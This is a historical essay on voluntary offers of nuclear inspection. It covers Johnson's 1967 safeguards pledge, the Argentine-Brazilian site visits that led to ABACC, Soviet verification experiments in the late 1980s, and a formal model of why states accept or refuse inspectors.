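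On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards were in force under the treaty. The United States had already let the agency inspect a few reactors, including the Yankee Rowe power station in Massachusetts from 1964, but the new offer covered the whole civilian industry.

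Britain made a similar offer on 4 December, two days after the United States. That is very little time to settle a policy for an entire nuclear industry, so Britain was probably coordinating with the United States rather than responding to it. West Germany's and Japan's reactions were the ones that mattered.

Johnson's offer was a conditional commitment that would take effect only when other countries, including West Germany and Japan, had accepted safeguards under the treaty.

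### Did the promise win over West Germany and Japan?

According to the State Department history, the American and British offers were "instrumental" in getting key industrial countries to accept the treaty, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. The timing is consistent with this account. On 18 January 1968, less than seven weeks after his offer, Johnson announced that the two superpowers would submit a complete draft with an agreed article on safeguards (Johnson, 1968, *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*).

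But that article also settled a separate dispute over Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate, which member states did not want the IAEA to replace. According to an internal American history released by the State Department, US negotiators believed in August 1967 that the treaty had to let Euratom's safeguards continue, while Soviet delegates were proposing wording of their own. The final text allowed countries to make safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group, which left room for Euratom. Johnson's offer did nothing to resolve that dispute, so it can't fully explain the breakthrough. Public praise from the West German and Japanese governments is also imperfect evidence of the offer's influence, since both had an interest in holding Johnson to his word.

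West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan not until 1976. But both ratified before the American safeguards agreement had reached the IAEA's board for approval, so they were willing to rely on a promise that the United States had not yet fulfilled. The promise probably removed the commercial objection, which the negotiators had been unable to remove in the treaty itself.

### Thirteen years' delay, then three plants

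In 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments finished working out what safeguards agreements under the treaty should contain. The United States signed its own agreement in November 1977. President Jimmy Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978, explaining that Johnson had wanted to show that safeguards would put no nation at a commercial disadvantage. The agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's offer.

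Under the agreement, the United States lists eligible plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The agency must use the same procedures as in countries without nuclear weapons, because gentler inspections would not have put American firms on an equal footing with firms there. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspectors at a chosen plant verify the design, review the accounts of nuclear material, take their own measurements and install monitoring equipment.

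The United States kept considerable control over these inspections. It can require inspectors to study sensitive designs on American premises instead of taking copies away, and the IAEA needs its consent to publish even a summary of the material inspectors have checked. It can also remove a plant from the inspection list if the plant takes on a military role, and move nuclear material from an inspected plant to one that inspectors may not enter. The inspections therefore could not show that the United States had stopped making bombs, but they were intended only to share the burden of being inspected.

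Paying for many of these inspections was hard to justify. The committee realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the countries without nuclear weapons put together, so inspecting every one would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed meeting the original complaint more cheaply by reserving full inspections for plants of advanced design or those that mattered most in international competition. Japan, Italy and West Germany endorsed the idea.

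In 1981 the IAEA picked two power reactors and a reactor fuel factory from a list of more than 200 plants. It then rotated its choices about every two years until 1988. The programme was more substantial than these small numbers suggest. By the end of 1984, the IAEA had selected every American commercial factory making fuel for power reactors, either for full inspection or for a lighter regime of reports and design checks. Foreign competitors cared about enrichment technology, and from 1983 to 1985 IAEA inspectors also had limited unannounced access to the machine halls of a new uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

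Interest faded once the treaty was well established. According to an undated NRC page, over 265 licensed facilities were on the list, and the IAEA had four of them selected at the time. By 2019 the IAEA's annual report named only one American site, a storage facility, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) attributes the neglect mainly to cost, because inspecting one more civilian plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons reveals almost nothing. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that safeguards at about 875 sites in the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's existing work.

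### The other nuclear powers follow, on easier terms

All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have such a *voluntary offer agreement*, as the IAEA's *Legally bound* explains. Britain's took effect in 1978, France's in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989. France and China had not yet joined the treaty when their agreements took effect.

Johnson's offer gave other states a form to copy, though it would be a stretch to say that it caused their offers, which came fourteen to twenty-two years later. They conceded little by copying it. The United States and Britain list all their civilian facilities as eligible, according to Hiroshima for Peace, whereas Arms Control Wonk describes the other three agreements as more restrictive. For 2018 the IAEA reported no sign of diversion in any of the five countries, but that finding covered only safeguarded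 material in the plants it had selected.

The original complaint also persisted after the treaty was signed. In 2010 the treaty's members jointly called for wider safeguards on peaceful plants in the nuclear-weapon states, and in 2013 one member of the IAEA's board was still urging those states to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants to inspectors. Johnson's promise helped get the treaty signed, but it did not oblige anyone to inspect on the scale his words suggested.

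### Argentina invites its rival to Pilcaniyeu

Argentina and Brazil had competed for leadership in South America since independence, and from the 1950s they also competed in nuclear technology. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without the bomb. Both also worked secretly on enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, the explosive material for a weapon. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium on a small scale at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that had been secret until then. It had informed Brazil's government shortly before the announcement.

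Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first civilian president after the military dictatorship, wanted to go much further. In 1985 his government proposed that Argentina and Brazil check each other's nuclear activities. Brazil would agree only to a joint working group, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, which draws on both governments' records. That October, a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. The following August, a Brazilian newspaper reported that the military had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon region. Brazil assured Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste.

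Alfonsín then invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to see Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. For *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) interviewed former officials from both countries as a group, with the declassified documents in front of them. Adolfo Saracho, who had run nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said that his side conceived the visit as "a unilateral gesture". Argentina hoped that Brazil would respond but did not require it to.

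Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then at Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that the first reaction in Brasília was "we will have to open Aramar". Aramar, the navy's enrichment centre at Iperó, near São Paulo, was also outside international safeguards. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission advised Sarney against the exchange, fearing it would lead to demands for still more openness. Sarney went ahead and showed Alfonsín around Aramar in April 1988. In November Argentina opened another sensitive plant, at Ezeiza, where it had been developing ways to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

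Few other episodes show so directly that one government opened a site because another had. The officials were speaking 25 years later, and Mallea and colleagues warn that such witnesses tend to make the cooperation sound smoother than it was. But Castro Neves's account doesn't flatter Brazil, since it suggests the country was pressured into responding.

### What the visitors saw

Sarney arrived with a party of about a hundred, and the presidents did not understand many of the technical explanations, according to Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's atomic energy commission. The specialists, who had general access to the facilities, learned more. They could get a good idea of each plant's size and capacity, but their hosts withheld details of the manufacturing processes as industrial secrets.

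These tours were not inspections. Argentine ambassador Carasales (1995) points out in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that none of the documents the two governments signed before 1989 contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". A guest on a guided tour can't establish whether uranium is missing or whether a second plant exists elsewhere.

Knowing the plant's size was still useful, because a small pilot plant could not supply a weapons programme. A Brazilian diplomat had already studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it was too weak for enriching significant quantities of uranium. Brazil's specialists could test that conclusion when they saw the plant.

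Staff of the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear commissions had been in contact since 1977, and Argentine scientists had visited a nuclear research institute in São Paulo in December 1986. That month the governments also agreed to work together on reactor fuel and instruments. The presidents built on this cooperation. According to a table in Nuclear Engineering International, their declaration after the Pilcaniyeu visit stated an intention to end secrecy about their nuclear programmes, and the one at Iperó made the working group a permanent committee.

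Brazil turned down mutual safeguards in 1985 but responded to a visit in 1987 with a return invitation, partly because this required much less of it. Its army, navy and air force each had nuclear projects, and according to Castro Neves each favoured safeguards on everyone's programme but its own. Brazil could invite visitors to one plant without all three agreeing.

Brazil had also caught up with Argentina in enrichment. In September 1987, between the two visits, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had mastered enrichment, before announcing it publicly. The Wilson Center's *Cable on Ambassador Rubens Ricupero's Meetings with President Alfonsín* (1987) records the mission. Ricupero later said that it was "as if we had tied the game". While Brazilian officials thought they were behind, they were reluctant to accept anything that might preserve Argentina's lead.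 Brazil's apparent response to Argentina's gesture may therefore partly reflect its own success in enrichment.

### From presidential tours to ABACC

The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilian-Argentine summit yields nuclear power pact* reported that Alfonsín, visiting Iperó, said the accord signed there "should end definitely any suspicion" about the two countries' intentions. Foreign governments were not satisfied. The visits had helped the two neighbours trust each other but gave nobody else a way to check.

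Both countries soon had new presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil. On 28 November 1990 they jointly declared that they would set up a common system to account for all nuclear material in both countries, run by a joint agency. They also agreed to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA and then to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, fully into force for their countries.

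A treaty signed in July 1991 made the commitments binding and formally established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both countries had insisted on their right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, but they also gave these up, because there is no technical difference between such a device and a bomb. In December they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear activities under international safeguards.

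ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, but the inspectors act for the agency, not their governments. Carasales explains that neither country could accept direct inspection by a former rival. The arrangement is unusual. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examines 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms control agreements and finds that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of them.

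The change from visits to inspections was larger than the change from secrecy to visits, because a president can stop issuing invitations, much as Iran later ended its voluntary cooperation with the IAEA. From 1991, neither government could lawfully shut inspectors out just because relations had cooled.

### Democracy, money or pressure from abroad?

The military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed the first nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980, after their governments had settled a long dispute over Brazil's Itaipu dam. That date doesn't fit very well with the common view that the return of civilian rule was responsible. Pereira (2017) also dates the start of the process to 1979, with soldiers leading it until 1982. Paul Findley, an American congressman, had proposed mutual inspection to both countries in 1977, also before the civilian governments. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed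 the idea at once, but Argentina's military government was interested and raised it repeatedly afterwards.

Democracy seems to explain more about the visits. Alfonsín could open Pilcaniyeu with little resistance because defeat in the Falklands War had discredited Argentina's armed forces. Brazil's armed forces were still powerful, and Mallea and colleagues argue that Sarney used his friendship with Alfonsín to strengthen his own authority over them. An invitation from abroad gave Sarney a reason to open a navy plant, which he might have struggled to do without one.

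High inflation and large foreign debts gave both governments a motive to stop competing, and Alfonsín's party cut the nuclear budget. Carasales recalls that officials had often justified new spending by the need to keep up with the other country. But a government short of money can cut a programme without showing it to anyone, so the economic crisis explains the end of the race better than it explains the tours. The crisis also hurt the cooperation that followed. When the nuclear commissions ran out of money for foreign travel, their staff met in border towns.

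A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that refused safeguards on all their nuclear activities. At first this pushed Argentina and Brazil towards secret enrichment at home, but it also gave them a shared grievance. By 1990, according to Carasales, officials in both countries had concluded that the outside world would not be satisfied without real verification. Menem was bringing Argentina closer to the United States at the time, and Ornstein recalled that Menem's foreign ministers were eager to move faster to please Washington.

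Carasales, an Argentine diplomat writing about his own country's achievement, concludes that international pressure "was not a deciding factor". His judgement is more convincing for the visits than for the later decision to accept IAEA inspectors. Alfonsín didn't need Washington to tell him to invite Sarney, but it is hard to see why two countries that already trusted each other would have ended decades of refusing full safeguards if foreign governments had not wanted them to.

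Perhaps most important, the two countries did not fear each other much. They had not fought since the 1820s, and although both kept open the option of nuclear explosions, Mallea and colleagues find that supporters of a bomb were few and isolated. The flights over Pilcaniyeu suggest real suspicion, but each side probably preferred mutual openness to a race. The relationship was already close to an assurance game, in which a visible first move can be enough to bring about cooperation. Alfonsín's invitation explains much of why Brazil opened Aramar when it did. ABACC came about more because of the next two presidents and the governments they wanted to satisfy.

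### What the first movers gave up

The United States gave up little beyond a commercial advantage. Its firms lost some staff time and ran some risk of leaking trade secrets, but only at a handful of plants at any one time. The inspectors came from an international agency with a duty of confidentiality, not from a competitor, and Washington could keep them out of any site with a direct role in national security. They did later check surplus military material at sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but only because President Clinton chose in 1993 to put it under safeguards. Most of the countries Washington hoped to persuade were bound by the treaty years before the first inspection in 1981, so it got what it wanted before it had to admit inspectors. Such a limited offer worked because West Germany and Japan wanted American industry to carry the same burden as their own, rather than proof that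 America had no bombs.

Argentina took a bigger risk. It showed its most sensitive plant, Pilcaniyeu, to the rival with the most reason to worry about it, before Brazil had promised anything in return. This was a credible signal, because a government building a weapon there would have had much more to hide. The plant was also embarrassing to show, because it used an older enrichment method than Aramar, whose centrifuges Ornstein admitted to envying. Yet even Argentina gave up less than it might seem. It had announced the plant's existence four years earlier, Brazil had already made a fair guess at its capacity, and the hosts kept their manufacturing secrets. If Brazil had not responded, Argentina would have lost some prestige and could have refused further visits.

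## What did Soviet openness to inspectors achieve between 1985 and 1990?

In 1985 the Soviet Union still refused almost every proposal for foreign inspection. In July 1989 it let American physicists hold a radiation detector above one of its nuclear warheads. This openness weakened the American objection that nobody could check whether Moscow kept its promises, and in several fields the United States admitted Soviet inspectors too. But the United States seldom matched the restraint that Soviet leaders offered at the same time, and its response varied considerably from field to field.

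| | Inspection the United States accepted | Restraint the United States accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests** | A joint experiment in 1988 and a treaty protocol in 1990 | A limit on the size of tests, ratified in 1990; no halt until 1992 |
| **Intermediate-range missiles** | Treaty inspections from 1988 | Destruction of the whole class, under a 1987 treaty |
| **Chemical weapons** | A Soviet visit to Tooele, Utah, in 1987 | None at first; an agreement to stop production in 1990 |
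| **Nuclear weapons on ships** | None | Removal of short-range weapons in 1991 |

The two superpowers started much further apart than Argentina and Brazil. American officials had long believed that a complete test ban needed some on-site inspection to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Soviet officials had consistently said it needed none, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The Reagan administration then raised the American standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as giving new emphasis to on-site inspection.

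### A halt to testing that the United States would not join

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would end on 31 December unless the United States joined it, but he kept renewing it after the Americans refused. In April 1986, after two American tests in three weeks, the Soviet government said it was free to resume testing, but it didn't do so until 26 February 1987, a few weeks after the first American test of that year.

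The Reagan administration gave two reasons for refusing to stop testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reports that a White House spokesman demanded "on-site measurement" of tests, but also said that the United States and its allies needed to go on testing. Admitting inspectors could have satisfied the demand for measurement, but it would not have answered the claim that testing had to continue.

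Western officials also doubted that Moscow gave up much by halting its tests. NATO believed the Soviet Union had finished testing warheads for two new missiles before it stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. Analysts at the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (1986) thought Gorbachev had aimed his August 1986 extension of the halt mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

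Soviet records partly support both sides. In December 1986 senior defence officials sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret paper, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. They counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that continuing it might harm Soviet security. Americans couldn't read the paper, so it couldn't persuade them that the Soviet Union was taking a risk. The same officials valued the moratorium for its political effect and wanted to use its ending to put further pressure on Washington, much as the sceptics suspected.

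### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The offer of inspection began separately, among scientists. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985. Velikhov told him that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to a memoir by Cochran and other American colleagues of Velikhov.

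On 22 May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, proposed that NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run monitoring stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. The two organizations signed an agreement six days later. Cochran (1987) recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and had the first station working by 9 July.

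The inspectors were university seismologists from California and Nevada, who worked in rotating teams of two alongside Soviet colleagues. By the end of August they had three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They started with portable instruments on the surface and later put more sensitive ones in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less background noise. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that the finished stations would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of TNT. Existing agreements allowed tests of up to 150,000 tons.

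According to *The Glasnost Tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the generals, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to turn off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed. From February 1987 an officer flew to each station a few days before every test, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. Getting the team back to restart them took so long that the stations were off about half the time that spring.

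The stations therefore couldn't measure Soviet tests, but they could help expose a secret one. The instruments would detect any explosion while they were running, and switching them off first would warn the Americans. NRDC soon began receiving advance notice of tests that Moscow had never previously announced.

### Each side offers the inspection that suits it

The Reagan administration made it hard for Soviet scientists to do the same in Nevada. They could visit the proposed station sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device for measuring the size of a blast. Because they declined, their visas allowed only seven days in the United States. The two teams chose the Nevada and California sites while in La Jolla, California, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. American seismologists placed temporary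 instruments at the sites in February 1987, and the three stations were in place by April 1988.

CORRTEX measures the power of a nuclear explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see it in 1986, so his government was also offering a form of inspection, but the Soviet and American offers served different policies. Seismic stations can detect whether anyone is testing, which a test ban requires. CORRTEX measures large tests that both sides have announced, so it is useful only if testing continues.

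The administration wanted CORRTEX to check the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which set the 150-kiloton limit. The two countries had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and American officials said that the Soviet Union had probably broken it. Part of their evidence came from an error about rocks. Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, *Y*, from its seismic magnitude, *m*, using a formula of this kind:

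*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave's energy than the rock below Kazakhstan, so *a* is higher for Soviet tests. Anyone who applies the Nevada value to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield. For example, if *b* were 0.75 and the difference in *a* were 0.3 (invented but plausible numbers), the estimate would be too high by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

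The stations in Kazakhstan could help correct this. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, and a seismic wave loses the same amount of energy in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan. By recording Nevada tests in Kazakhstan, seismologists could measure the loss and adjust their estimates of Soviet tests. Cochran reported in April 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was not neutral, but he also cited the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who had reached a similar conclusion without the new stations.

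### From private stations to the Joint Verification Experiment

The stations had their clearest political effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC attributes the vote to moderate members who saw its project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The project probably helped, although the House had already passed a resolution favouring a test ban before NRDC signed its agreement. Negotiators for the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

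In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test their verification methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The two governments used the results to write a new protocol to the 1974 treaty, and signed the protocol in June 1990. It allows each side to make measurements close to the other's larger tests and to record them at seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty took effect that December.

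Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian account of the seismic project, credit the scientists' joint work with breaking the deadlock in the test talks. The protocol lends this some support, since it includes seismic stations inside both countries as well as the American method. But the outcome was much closer to what Reagan wanted than to Gorbachev's goal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* (1987), Moscow still preferred a complete halt. Instead, it got American acceptance of inspection and of a 150-kiloton limit, while both countries went on testing. The United States stopped only in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

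### Inspecting exercises and missiles

The first binding right of inspection concerned conventional forces. Thirty-five states had been negotiating in Stockholm since January 1984 over ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. In August 1986 the Soviet ambassador said his country could agree to on-site inspections, and in September Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to accept inspection from the air. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1987. States had to announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead, and any of them could send inspectors to check another's activities.

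Reagan called the agreement the first East–West accord in which the Soviet Union had agreed to inspection of military activities on its territory (Reagan Library, 1986). He added that treaties to cut forces would need very different provisions, but that both sides could now gain experience of inspecting. There were too few inspections to do much to prevent an attack. Lundin regards the agreement as a breakthrough in principle and notes that military leaders resisted it in several countries, "not only in Moscow".

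During talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Soviet openness made Americans aware of their own reluctance to admit inspectors. In early 1987 the United States was asking for wide rights to inspect suspicious sites at short notice. When Soviet negotiators proved willing to go at least as far, American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. In August the administration narrowed its proposal, officially because a complete ban on these missiles would be easier to check than a limit on their number. This is true, since a single missile would prove a violation under a ban, but the worry about secrets clearly mattered as well.

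The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December still gave each side more access than any earlier arms agreement between them. Inspectors could visit declared missile sites at short notice, and each country could station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States matched Soviet restraint here, since both sides had to destroy all their missiles of this class, although the Soviet Union had about twice as many. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two countries later extended inspections to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

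Something similar happened with chemical weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed a worldwide ban under which inspectors could go almost anywhere at short notice. A government can safely demand such access as long as it expects the other side to refuse, but the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987. In 1991 the United States itself proposed letting the host limit what inspectors could see.

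### What visitors to Krasnoyarsk could and couldn't establish

In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation and suspected it would guide missile defences in battle. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites.

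In September 1987 Velikhov arranged for three members of Congress, four of their staff and two scientists to spend about four hours at the site. They took roughly 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found shoddy construction with no protection against a nuclear blast, and judged that the radar was unlikely ever to guide missile defences. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

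The visitors were right about the radar's purpose but wrong about the treaty. Katayev (1986), an official on the Central Committee's staff, had already admitted in an internal note that the direction the radar faced contradicted the treaty. That direction was visible from space, and the violation didn't depend on how thick the walls were. The visitors' finding on the radar's purpose wasn't new to the American government, because the CIA had concluded in a secret report of June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system and that the builders had put it in the wrong place to save money.

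The State Department therefore had good reason to say that such tours were "no substitute for effective verification", and on 16 September the Senate repeated its demand that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In October Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on dismantlement. In November senior Soviet officials still hoped to trade the radar for American concessions, such as a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted that it had violated the treaty. Hoffman counts the admission as a result of Velikhov's campaign for openness, but Washington's refusal to bargain probably contributed at least as much.

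### Shikhany and Tooele

In August 1987 the Soviet Union invited all the countries negotiating a chemical weapons ban to its secret base at Shikhany, on the Volga. Until that spring it had not admitted having such weapons. Representatives of 45 countries came in October and saw 19 types of munition and a mobile unit for destroying them. The chief American negotiator, Max Friedersdorf, found the visit encouraging but thought the weapons looked outmoded. The British government called it "a welcome, albeit limited, step" (UK Parliament, *Chemical weapons*).

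Soviet experts visited the American chemical weapons depot at Tooele, Utah, the following month, but the American invitation had come before the Shikhany visit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Visit U.S. Chemical Arms Bases* reports that the United States had shown its facilities to other countries' experts in 1983, when the Soviet Union declined to come. The Soviet Union did not accept until four years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow.

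The visits did not lead the United States to match Soviet restraint. Gorbachev had announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons, but on 16 December, less than a month after the Tooele visit, the United States began producing a new type. Congress had approved production on the grounds that the Soviet Union had built up a huge stockpile while America had produced nothing since 1969, and showing visitors 19 munitions could not remove that imbalance. In late December the Soviet government disclosed the size of its stockpile. The two countries signed an agreement in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their weapons, but it never entered into force.

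### A warhead in the Black Sea

American and Soviet negotiators were also arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US Navy opposed any limits, and critics said nobody could verify them. In December 1987, the two governments agreed to experiment with ways to verify limits. According to Cochran (1989), the United States then did nothing, so Cochran and Velikhov arranged their own experiment.

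On 5 July 1989 Cochran's team boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had removed all but one of its nuclear missiles. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) describes placing a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the remaining warhead. It picked up gamma rays from plutonium and uranium, and Soviet scientists in a helicopter about 70 metres away detected neutrons from the plutonium. A shielded warhead would have been much harder to find.

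The Soviet hosts had reason to worry that the measurements would reveal too much. They allowed the Americans ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, but the team collected about 24 minutes of data by adding periods for "setup and calibration". The team concluded that such short measurements would not reveal the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disputed this, and Cochran later heard that American weapons scientists had worked out the general type of warhead by comparing the data with their own designs. He thinks the leak did no harm.

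The United States didn't open a ship in return. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. He wrote that this did not fit the navy's operating procedures, that reloading the weapons in a crisis could alarm the other side, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify the arrangement. Less than two years later, President Bush removed those weapons from surface ships without verification, so the lack of inspection can't have been the decisive objection.

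### Why did the arms agreements come about?

Kydd sees these years as successful reassurance, in which major Soviet concessions convinced Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. He gives most weight to steps like the INF Treaty, the troop cuts Gorbachev announced in 1988, and Soviet acceptance of the revolutions in Eastern Europe. The visits fit his account only as minor signals. They impressed some members of Congress, but in November 1987, after the Shikhany visit, Friedersdorf still told reporters that "we don't deal with them on trust", according to The Press' *Arms experts at odds over pact* (1987). He wanted a treaty so tight that the Soviet Union could not cheat. Soviet openness mattered to officials like him because it made such a treaty possible, whatever they believed about Gorbachev.

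The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises the role of scientists who worked with counterparts on the other side of the Cold War. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that an adviser who persuaded the leader could change policy quickly, whereas American scientists could reach officials easily but had to persuade many of them. Velikhov's career supports this. He got approval for the seismic stations within days, and Gorbachev overruled the head of a weapons laboratory to provide the warhead on the *Slava*. But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), Velikhov himself said that officials had the most influence and that "the driving force" was Akhromeyev. Scientists probably did more to determine which sites opened, and when, than to bring about the treaties.

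Others explain the agreements by Soviet economic weakness. The heavy burden of military spending on a struggling economy was a good reason to want fewer weapons but a poor reason to invite inspectors, as a dispute over the Sary Shagan test range shows. The Pentagon claimed that lasers there could attack satellites. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed letting Americans see for themselves that this was false. Central Committee staff advised against it in their *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (National Security Archive), because the lasers were so old that visitors would think the country either extremely backward or insincere. They also asked why the Soviet Union should prove that it lacked a weapon its enemy feared. The leadership rejected the proposal, and Americans did not see the lasers until July 1989, when von Hippel called them "sort of a relic".

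Western pressure explains the form of Soviet openness better than its timing. American governments had been asking for on-site inspection since the 1950s, and Soviet leaders nearly always refused. Reagan's military build-up may have made an agreement more attractive to them, but it was well under way before 1985 and had not opened any of these sites. The Soviet leadership changed that year. Once Gorbachev had decided to admit inspectors, American demands did much to determine what they would check, and Reagan's refusal to accept less helped him get the INF and threshold treaties largely on his terms. Gorbachev never got the test ban he had wanted when he made his first offer.

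## Why were other offers of inspection refused or withdrawn?

A government that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors, because the access that proves compliance can also reveal the government's weaknesses to a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. It helps explain why the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for flights over its territory, and why neither the visits to biological laboratories in the early 1990s nor Iran's voluntary acceptance of wider nuclear inspections lasted. But Russian deception did more to end the laboratory visits, and the main weakness of Iran's offer was that it was easy to withdraw.

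### How much access is enough, and how much is too much?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The second state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if the first state admits inspectors than if the second has only spies and satellites. By avoiding an arms race or a war, the two states together save *S*, which is the most that the second can offer the first for complying. Being armed is worth *G* more to the first state than being caught. If the future matters almost as much as the present, the first state won't cheat when

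[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the cheater's expected loss. A cheater loses the reward for complying if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other side detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 5 and *G* = 30, the right side is 2, so *τ* must be at least one third. If new weapons would shift the balance of power more, raising *G* to 50, *τ* must be at least 0.78.

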